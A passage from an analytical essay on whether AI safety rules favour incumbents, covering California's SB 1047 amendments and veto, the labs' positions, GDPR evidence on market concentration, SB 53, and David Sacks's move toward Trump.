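Finally, the bill provided for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would give more people access to the computing power AI research needs. A 14-member consortium would have planned it if the legislature funded the work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the bill but warned senators that making the cluster depend on gifts from big technology companies could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". The final text still allowed private donations if the University of California ran the cluster.

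### How the bill changed between April and August

The bill that critics first attacked was tougher and vaguer than later versions. The California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 had no cost test. It covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or enough computing power that its developer could expect it to perform as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. Because training becomes more efficient every year, the performance clause would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. It could eventually have applied to a start-up that only matched what OpenAI had done years earlier.

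The April text let a developer exempt its model from most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, even taking later modifications into account. But a senior person had to certify this under penalty of perjury, which a two-person company might well have found frightening. Later versions replaced the performance clause with the $100 million floor, which removed much of the threat to small firms.

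The April text also called for a Frontier Model Division, a new office that could charge developers fees to cover its costs. Developers without an exemption would have to follow its relevant guidance. The division was the part of SB 1047 closest to the "federal software commission" that Sacks had predicted, but it was a state office and could not license anyone.

Another clause would have helped small companies against large ones. It would have required cloud companies, and labs that sold access to covered models, to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, wanted the clause because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to much of the computing power their smaller rivals needed. The final bill left it out. That removal is probably the first place to look for a change that favoured incumbents,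 since the big cloud companies were the obvious beneficiaries.

In the summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the self-exemption, putting the Division under a board and requiring outside audits from 2028. The largest set of changes came in August, when the bill passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The August amendments:

- abolished the Frontier Model Division before it had begun, and gave some of its work to an existing agency
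- replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement, so the bill no longer carried any criminal penalties
- required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe
- added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning
- limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger

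The amendments made one requirement stricter by bringing the outside audits forward to 2026. Wiener said he had accepted several changes Anthropic asked for, so a leading lab did help shape the text, which is the kind of influence Sacks warned about. But most of the changes eased the bill's requirements for everyone it covered, and the new fine-tuning threshold exempted some smaller companies entirely.

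The bill began with almost no opposition in the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it by 9 votes to 0 on 2 April, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and the full Senate by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine even though the bill had become milder, so the summer's lobbying is a more likely cause than the text alone.

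### What the hosts told Altman about it

The bill came up on the podcast in May 2024, when one of the hosts asked Altman what he thought of California's proposed regulations. Altman said most of the ones he had seen concerned him, and that he had "a general fear of the states all doing this".

A few minutes later another speaker, apparently Friedberg, said that the proposal and some federal bills basically required the federal government to audit a company's software and model weights, and that "you need their checkmark in order to deploy it". He thought anyone who read the proposals would want to pull their hair out.

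This was wrong about SB 1047. The hosts recorded the interview in the second week of May, shortly after an amendment of 30 April. Under the mid-April text, developers would test their own models, run their own audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", and send certificates to a state office, not a federal one. A developer whose model passed its tests after training could file that certificate up to 30 days after releasing the model. The state office could issue standards and set up an optional accreditation scheme for outside inspectors, but the bill gave it no power to examine weights or approve a release. The late-spring text in the CalMatters record kept this arrangement and delayed the harshest remedies, such as a court order to delete a model, until 2026.

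The complaint had some basis. A developer without an exemption had to follow the Division's guidance, swear to its compliance and withhold any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase no court had yet applied to AI. A company lawyer might have wanted the Division's informal approval before a launch, which would have given the Division some of the power of a licensing agency. But that is a prediction about how lawyers would behave, and the host said the bill itself required approval.

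Opponents made similar mistakes in written statements. On 8 May a coalition of business groups told senators, in a letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), that the bill would require developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The April amendments had already made that step optional and renamed it.

Altman agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and did not correct the host. The exchange is awkward for the podcast's original argument because Sacks had accused Altman a year earlier of going straight for regulatory capture, and now the hosts and Altman were complaining together about the country's most important AI safety bill.

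This exchange doesn't show what Sacks thought of SB 1047. When Calacanis asked for his impressions after the interview, he talked about OpenAI's board and the prospects for AI assistants rather than the California bill. His view can't be inferred from Friedberg's apparent view of the bill or from Marc Andreessen's.

### Three developers under the final bill

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model for $2 million, a mid-sized company trains a new model for $50 million, and a leading lab trains one for $500 million. Applying the bill's compute test requires estimating how much computation each budget buys. In 2024 the lowest prices for renting an Nvidia H100 chip were roughly $2 an hour. If the chip sustained about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, each dollar bought around 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

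| | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Leading lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power | $2 million, fine-tuning | $50 million, new model | $500 million, new model |
| Approximate operations | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Above the compute figure? | No | No | Yes |
| Above the dollar figure? | No | No | Yes |
| Safety plan, shutdown, tests, audits and incident reports | None | None | All |
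| Whistleblower duties | None | None | All |
| Largest civil penalty, first violation | None | None | $50 million |
| Largest civil penalty, later violation | None | None | $150 million |

At higher rental prices each dollar would buy less computing power, so the two smaller companies would be further from the limits. If chips became much cheaper, the mid-sized company could pass 10²⁶ operations, but the dollar test would still exempt it until it spent more than $100 million on a single model. It would then have the same duties as the lab, which might be a burden for a challenger spending nearly everything it had on one attempt to catch up.

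The start-up's case is more complicated because it depends on another company's model. If that model is too small to be covered, the bill affects neither company. Every open-weight model in 2024 was too small. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

If Meta spent $500 million on its next model and wanted to publish the weights, SB 1047 would require it to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" caused a critical harm, and to test how others might modify it. Meta would not need a way to shut down a start-up's copy, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. But because Meta could not recall the weights if somebody found a dangerous use for them, it might publish a weaker model, wait longer, or offer access only through its own servers.

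The start-up would then have no new free models to build on. It could still use older models or pay Meta's prices for access to new ones. This is a serious argument that the bill could have hurt small companies even though it exempted them.

Another clause voided any contract that shifted liability onto customers in exchange for access to a model. This protected start-ups from taking on the liability of much larger companies, but it also made the choice harder for Meta, which could not publish the weights and pass the legal risk to whoever downloaded them.

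The definition of a derivative also had what looks like a drafting error. As written, a fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within the 3 × 10²⁵ limit. The start-up's $2 million version would not qualify as a fine-tuned copy, although it might qualify as a copy "combined with other software". This gap would not have reassured Meta much, since a court could still find that Meta's original model had materially enabled any harm the start-up's version caused.

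How much the start-up would have lost depends on how dangerous the next open model was. If careful tests found nothing alarming, Meta would have had a good defence and little reason to withhold the model. If they found that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the law would have kept it off the market, as intended, and the start-up's loss would have to be weighed against the danger avoided.

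### Who took which side

By May, CalMatters listed about 40 supporters and nine opponents from the Senate Judiciary Committee's April hearing. The supporters included AI safety groups, some with money from the donors Sacks later attacked, an ironworkers' union, and small AI companies such as Imbue and Elicit. No leading lab was among them. All nine opponents were business or trade associations.

One of those opponents, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". It reasoned that a company building on an existing large model had lighter duties than one training a new model, so the bill would encourage everyone to depend on existing models. The argument has some force, though it applied only to new models on an enormous scale. But the Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group whose backers have included Amazon and Google. Incumbents had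 little reason to fund a campaign against the bill if they expected it to entrench them, and a large company can warn about incumbent protection simply because it dislikes a rule.

The companies took positions on the bill over the summer. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that it would make AI less safe and "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose it. The same day, Amodei told Newsom that Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the competing lab xAI, posted on 26 August that the decision was "a tough call" but California should probably pass the bill.

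| Who | Position | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | The law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California; the federal government should set the rules |
| Google | Against | Its trade associations wanted federal standards and feared a patchwork of state laws |
| Meta | Against | The law would discourage open models and rely on standards that did not exist |
| Anthropic | Critical in July, cautiously favourable in August | It wanted less enforcement before any harm; the amendments met many of its concerns |
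| Elon Musk (xAI) | For | The state should regulate AI as it does any product that may endanger the public |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors in start-ups | Against | Liability for other people's misuse would hurt open models and small companies |
| Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, computer scientists | Against | The law would harm open research; Ng wanted to regulate uses, not the technology |
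| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig | For | The bill was the least that effective regulation required |
| Eight Democrats in Congress from California, and separately Nancy Pelosi | Against | The science of testing was immature, and the law could hurt open models and the state's economy |
| More than 100 current and former employees of leading labs | For | The most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and testing them was feasible |

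The simplest version of the incumbent-protection argument fits SB 1047 poorly. If safety rules reliably protect the leaders, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the bill or at least stayed quiet, but both opposed it. They knew their own costs and their rivals' weaknesses better than any outsider, and they evidently expected to lose more from the bill than gain. The argument also doesn't easily explain the employees' letter supporting the bill, because many signers could not expect to profit from it and worked for companies that opposed it.

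Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a company may want federal licensing and still oppose a state law. Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could refuse companies entry to the market. SB 1047 would not have created that barrier, since any rival that met its conditions could launch whenever it liked. It would have required audits, exposed developers to lawsuits and protected whistleblowers, in only one state. OpenAI's opposition is therefore consistent with a wish for regulatory capture in Washington, but also with Altman's stated view that the dangers are international and state laws are clumsy, or with a wish to avoid being sued.

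This reply leaves room for suspicion about OpenAI's motives, but if SB 1047 was not the sort of rule that an incumbent would want, its opponents could not also object that it favored incumbents. Sacks's critics, in turn, cannot use OpenAI's resistance in 2024 to prove that its request in 2023 was not self-interested.

Meta's position is a poor test of the theory. Although Meta was as large as an incumbent, it competed as a challenger by giving its models away, partly to weaken rivals that sold access to theirs. A law that made open release riskier threatened Meta more than it threatened OpenAI, so Meta had good commercial reasons to make the same argument as the start-ups.

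Anthropic fits Sacks's later account better than OpenAI does. It already had a written safety policy, and in July it asked for a law based on plans that companies write for themselves, with less power for officials to intervene before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic could have complied with such a law at little expense. But a company trying to keep out competitors would hardly have asked the state to ease the bill's requirements for them too, or sent the governor such a lukewarm letter when its support mattered most.

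Musk's support is even harder to explain as an attempt to protect the leading AI companies. xAI was little more than a year old and trying to overtake OpenAI, so it was the kind of newcomer critics said the bill would crush. But it had raised $6 billion that May and could easily pay an auditor. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade and was suing OpenAI, so both conviction and rivalry may have motivated him.

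The investors' opposition is the least informative. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator could reasonably fear for the open models used by the companies they funded, but they had money at stake, as the labs did. Li had recently founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, though that does not refute her argument about open research.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, nearly the opposite of the one Sacks usually made to AI regulation, was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by concentrating on the most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

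He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

If Newsom described the bill correctly, it would have directly burdened only the biggest developers. His veto message therefore counts against the claim that SB 1047 would have protected incumbents. The alternative he seemed to prefer could be worse for start-ups, because a rule covering any AI system used in medicine or hiring would reach thousands of small companies that have never trained a model. Such a rule would be closer to Friedberg's wish to regulate "outcomes and applications", although it would normally impose duties before any harm had occurred.

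Newsom's worry about small models was reasonable. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, and the run used roughly a thirtieth of the bill's 10²⁶ operations, so V3 would have fallen below both thresholds. The state could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not have removed the $100 million minimum. That minimum protected start-ups, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

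It is less clear why this was a reason for a veto. A law that covers some dangerous models is usually better than no law, unless it makes people careless about the rest. Newsom suggested it might, but gave no evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, was exasperated by this passage. He thought the state had to make sure developers built powerful systems safely, because restrictions on how people use a finished system are very hard to enforce. Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

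The objection about uses also doesn't address much of the bill's purpose. Rules about settings work well when the danger comes from the setting, as it does when a hospital relies on a chatbot for diagnoses. But a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous to anyone its user can reach, and a user who wants to make one will not report that to regulators. Newsom's approach is much better suited to problems like biased hiring software than to the catastrophes Wiener wanted to prevent.

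The message does not establish why Newsom vetoed the bill. He had heard from the labs, the investors and senior members of his own party, and he governed a state whose budget depends heavily on the technology industry. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts, including Li, would help the state design guardrails for AI. Their work informed SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed a year later.

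For the time being, the large labs had what they had asked for. Wiener said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He overstated this slightly, since Biden's reporting requirement was still in force, though it would end less than four months later.

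## Whether safety rules favour large companies

The labs' positions on SB 1047 are weak evidence of the bill's economic effects, because a company can misjudge a rule or dislike it for several reasons. A better test is to estimate what a rule would cost firms of different sizes and look at how comparable rules affected other markets.

### A $2 million bill

Suppose a safety rule costs every company $2 million a year in lawyers, testers and paperwork, whatever its size. A firm with annual revenue of $10 million would spend a fifth of that revenue on compliance. If it normally keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit, the bill is twice its profit, and it has to find new investors, raise prices or close. A firm with revenue of $10 billion and the same profit margin would lose 0.2 per cent of its profit.

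| Compliance bill as a share of revenue | Firm earning $10 million | Firm earning $600 million | Firm earning $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies to everyone | 20% | 0.33% | 0.02% |
| Rule exempts firms earning under $500 million | 0% | 0.33% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the rule costs the small firm a thousand times as much as the large firm, relative to revenue. An exemption makes the rule slightly favour the small firm. The thousandfold gap is an upper limit because part of the cost grows with the business. For example, a lab that releases ten models a year has to test all ten.

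So the fixed-cost argument is correct for a rule that covers everyone but mostly fails for one with a well-placed exemption, though such exemptions may not last.

### How an exemption can fail

An exemption that depends only on a compute threshold can shrink as computing gets cheaper. At the 2024 rental prices used earlier for SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If the price per operation halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million after four years and $17.5 million after six, so the same rule would cover much smaller companies. A minimum training cost in dollars, like the one in SB 1047, prevents this.

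A start-up can also outgrow its exemption, which matters more when the revenue threshold is low. If complying costs $2 million, a firm that crosses a $10 million threshold must spend a fifth of its revenue on it, and its founders might prefer to stay small. At a $500 million threshold, the same cost is 0.4 per cent of revenue, and hardly any founders would limit their firm's growth to avoid it.

A rule such as SB 1047 can exempt every start-up and still deprive them of the free open-weight models they build on, if it makes Meta reluctant to publish those models. A size threshold for start-ups can't fix this, because the duty falls on the company that supplies the models.

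### What happened after GDPR

Economists have studied these effects most closely under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how firms collect and share personal data, applies to small firms as well as large ones, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly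 because Google and Facebook gained share.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. Advertising, the category that regulators criticized most, was the only one where some of the effect lasted. Concentration there rose by 25.3 per cent at first and was still 6.3 per cent higher in December. Three-quarters of the initial drop in supplier use came within two days of the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything but the law. The later figures are less certain, because use of these suppliers had been growing for years and the study had no unaffected group of sites for comparison. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so the rebound may have happened only because websites stopped worrying about enforcement.

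The study also suggests that an exemption could fail if customers think large suppliers are legally safer. Websites may have kept Google for that reason, regardless of what compliance cost smaller suppliers. A hospital choosing between a famous lab's model and a start-up's might reason the same way. The exemption would then do the start-up little good, because the hospital would want the safety documents that the law had excused the start-up from producing.

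The effect on newcomers looks much larger in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the loss was not limited to apps that few people would have wanted. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that users would eventually lose about 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps.

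GDPR applied to apps from any country that handled Europeans' data, so Janßen and colleagues also struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison, which makes their estimates less certain. Entry began to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been planning ahead, or the decline may have been unrelated. Entry also fell by half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is an unlikely explanation. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those shares are well below what the headline figures might suggest, but the survey missed developers who had already given up and could not count apps that nobody began.

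Other studies give a more mixed picture. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the regulation had no large effect on how tracking companies were distributed across apps in Britain's Play Store, where Google and Facebook stayed dominant. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), describes small and medium-sized firms as increasingly disadvantaged, but it relies partly on the website study, so its support is not fully independent.

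In one market, GDPR helped newcomers displace the leader. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked the companies that sell the pop-ups websites use to ask permission to track visitors. Fewer than 20 were active before the law. Cookiebot and OneTrust entered afterwards and quickly eroded Iubenda's lead, and OneTrust now has the largest share worldwide, at 27.6 per cent. Google entered only in 2020 and is already second. These companies sell compliance, so a new law was likely to help them. The AI equivalent would be start-ups that test and audit other companies' models.

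GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI safety rules, mainly because it covered nearly everybody. A one-person app business had to comply, while SB 1047 would have exempted nearly every company. GDPR also reduced revenue, not just raised costs, and 38 per cent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their income had fallen. An app can cost very little to make, so a modest legal bill may stop anyone from making it. A $2 million bill adds 1.4 per cent to the cost of training a $140 million model. GDPR is a much better warning about broad rules on the *uses* of AI, which Newsom seemed to prefer in his veto message.

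### What AI companies ask for

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy specialists, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none, rather than rules that would keep out competitors. The paper defines regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, which includes lobbying for either outcome. Most interviewees also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

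Only three of them discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of the three were doubtful. A think-tank executive said that AI developers had not yet made their products profitable, so protecting a market position was not yet a goal, but that reason has not held up well. An economist's view has held up better. It was that worrying about rules keeping rivals out made no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

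A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's view. The staffer thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing more while their competitors have to meet the same standard.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions politicians discuss at all. In 13, they pointed to direct lobbying. One example of agenda-setting was Anthropic's publication of its own safety policy, which then becomes the natural starting point for a law. Another was the claim that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, an argument Sacks has used himself.

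Someone who shares Sacks's suspicions could object to the study on several grounds. The researchers approached nobody at a developer of general-purpose AI, and the published list of roles includes no start-up founder or investor, so the people most likely to complain about barriers to entry were missing. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy. The interviews also took place just as Wiener was introducing SB 1047, before anyone had seen how the labs would react to a serious bill.

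The labs' later conduct mostly supports the interviewees' view, as do some writers who dislike regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The greater risk, it argues, is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions would use the regulator to protect themselves from AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives more weight to the risk from technology companies, because officials who don't understand AI have to ask the dominant firms to explain it, which could happen even if no company asked for regulatory barriers.

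*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, makes the broadest claim of capture. They searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns in how companies influence regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show that companies try to influence policy, but they are a poor way to measure how often companies succeed or whether smaller competitors suffer.

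OpenAI mainly asked for fewer rules in 2025. In its March submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, it asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. But it also proposed in the submission that US allies ban Chinese-made models that posed privacy and security risks, and it named DeepSeek, whose free models were competing with OpenAI's. That proposal fits Gurley's accusation about open-source rivals much better than OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does, although the security concern might also be genuine.

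By 2026 AI companies were openly divided over safety rules. OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against strict rules, Anthropic was funding one in favour of safeguards, and some lab leaders were proposing a regulator for their own industry.

### SB 53, a rule in force

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

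A large frontier developer must:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give staff who work on safety an anonymous way to report dangers

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

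A frontier developer below the revenue line has far fewer duties. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. Developers that train only smaller models, including nearly every start-up, have no reporting duties under the law.

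The revenue test favours start-ups over established companies that are new to AI. A start-up with $5 billion of investors' money and no sales stays in the lighter tier, but a bank or carmaker would become a large developer as soon as it trained its first frontier model, even if it had never sold any AI.

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill (KQED, 2025). Its endorsement said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and create a "level playing field", a phrase Senator Wiener's office also used (Anthropic, 2025). The former congressional staffer had predicted almost exactly this, and it is the best evidence for Sacks's account of Anthropic.

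But the law lets each company write its own plan and only requires it to publish the plan and follow it, so competitors don't have to match Anthropic. A rival could write a looser plan and spend less on complying. If anything, the company with the strictest promises has the most to lose by breaking them. The competitors with heavy duties are also very large, and Anthropic praised the exemption for start-ups.

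The opposition to SB 53 is even harder to fit to the theory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) does not list OpenAI, Google or Meta by name among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued for national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They complained, among other things, that it focused on large developers. Citing DeepSeek, they wrote that small companies could build dangerous models too, and that the law should consider a model's risk instead of its maker's size.

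Newsom's expert group had said much the same, so the point was reasonable on safety grounds. But acting on it would have affected competition by extending the heavier duties to smaller companies. A year after the Chamber of Progress warned that SB 1047 would entrench incumbents, other trade groups for large technology companies objected to the clause that did most to prevent this.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after pressure from the industry. According to the committee's analysis, the September version dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. It also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared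 mid-sized companies. Industry pressure made the bill easier on large and small companies alike, which is closer to what Wei's interviewees feared than to what Stigler described.

The law's narrower scope soon mattered. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

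Nobody has yet measured what SB 53 costs companies or whether it has kept any out of the market. It took effect only in January 2026, and the state's first reports are due in 2027. Those reports will not answer either question, because the law does not require any agency to count compliance costs or new companies. The incident report will also be anonymous, according to Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company just above the law's revenue threshold would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue on it. The $2 million is a guess, and may well be too high for companies that already publish the documents the law requires.

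SB 53 also gives some support to Sacks's prediction that rules spread. Its findings state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can make them. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules themselves and companies to have to give more detail about their tests. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws of their own. Complying with three similar laws costs less than complying with three different ones but more than complying with one, and the extra legal work is a fixed cost that a large company absorbs more easily.

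### Which rules protect incumbents most

"AI regulation" covers several tools, and they affect competition in quite different ways.

| Tool | Main cost to a newcomer | Does exempting small firms help? | Risk of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Waiting, and the chance of refusal | Yes, until the firm competes at the frontier | High |
| Restrictions on open weights | Loss of free models to build on | Hardly, because the rule binds the supplier | High for firms that build on others' models |
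| Liability for harm | Insurance, legal risk and cautious customers | Partly | Uncertain |
| Disclosure | Staff time and some lost secrecy | Yes | Low |

The case is strongest for licensing, because compliance is a small part of the cost of entering this market and time is a large part. Suppose a start-up borrows $1 billion at 10 per cent interest to train a model, then waits six months for a licence. It pays about $50 million in interest, 25 times the $2 million compliance bill, while its model goes out of date and established rivals keep selling theirs. An official can also refuse the licence altogether, and the truckers Stigler wrote about faced this kind of rule.

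A licensing agency can reduce the harm by setting deadlines or letting newcomers reuse earlier evidence. In 1984, Congress allowed makers of generic drugs to rely on the original manufacturer's safety trials, and generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. It is less obvious how this would work for AI, since a new model is not a copy of an old one.

Restrictions on open weights would mainly hurt the small firms that build on free models. They might have little effect on a company that trains its own, and could even help it by removing a free competitor. The leading closed labs would gain customers without having to lobby. Exemptions are a weaker answer to this part of the hosts' argument than to any other.

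Liability could favour large companies or start-ups. A large company has more to lose in court, while a start-up with few assets can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid, so the threat of a lawsuit may restrain the large company more. But the GDPR study suggests that nervous customers turn to big suppliers. The effect also depends on the legal standard, since one based on the leading labs' precautions, as in SB 1047, is worse for a newcomer than one based on the danger of its own model.

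The argument that safety rules favour large companies is weakest for disclosure rules, which make up most of SB 53. Published safety plans may even help newcomers, who can read how the leading companies test their models without paying for the research. Sacks was originally objecting to a licence in 2023, and his economic argument against that is a good one, though the number of companies a licence would hold back depends on the threshold for needing one.

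## How Sacks came to the White House, and what part the argument played

A little over a year after he accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture, Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Donald Trump at his San Francisco home. Six months later Trump gave him a job in the White House. The argument may have led to the job, but most of the other explanations have better evidence behind them.

### From Trump critic to Trump fundraiser

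Sacks began supporting Trump late. He gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney in 2012 and $33,400 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, then sat out the 2020 election, according to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek (2024). After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Sacks said Trump had disqualified himself from national office. For 2024 he first backed Ron DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and co-hosted fundraisers for Kennedy and Vivek Ramaswamy.

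*The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), George Packer's profile of Sacks in The Atlantic, dates his turn towards Trump's movement to the weeks after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, when Facebook and Twitter banned Trump. Sacks stopped calling Trump a threat to democracy and began to denounce "Big Tech oligarchs" who threatened free speech. This was more than two years before the *All-In* hosts first argued at length about AI rules. His quarrel with the largest technology companies therefore began over censorship, and regulatory capture later became his second complaint against some of them.

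The fundraiser, which Palihapitiya co-hosted, took place on 6 June 2024, a week after a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies. About 80 people came, paying up to $300,000 each or $500,000 a couple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). The guests included executives from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, some AI leaders, and JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio and a possible running mate. Harmeet Dhillon, a Republican official who spoke for the campaign, said the evening raised $12 million.

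Trump talked for about an hour about AI, cryptocurrency and border security, among other subjects. He complained about deepfakes of himself, and a young AI executive responded by explaining encrypted keys in detail. The newspaper's account does not mention licensing or the leading labs, but it is a short summary and may have left them out.

Sacks hoped the dinner would raise money and also encourage other technology leaders to support Trump openly. He had told his listeners the week before that other leaders supported Trump privately, and that the event might start a "preference cascade", in which each person who admits to an unpopular opinion makes it easier for the next to do so.

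Two weeks after the dinner, Trump appeared on *All-In*, praised Sacks's house and promised green cards to foreign graduates of American colleges. *What does Trump's AI czar want?*, an interview about Sacks, suggests that the dinner "really cemented the deal" between the two men. By its account, the complaints that resonated with Trump came from crypto founders, who felt persecuted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had trouble getting bank accounts. Sacks came away impressed by Trump's instincts, which he summed up as cutting regulations, keeping taxes reasonable and making peace deals.

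### The platform and the convention

The Republican Party released its platform on 8 July 2024 (Leighton, 2024, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*). The platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI because, it said, the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (quoted in R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

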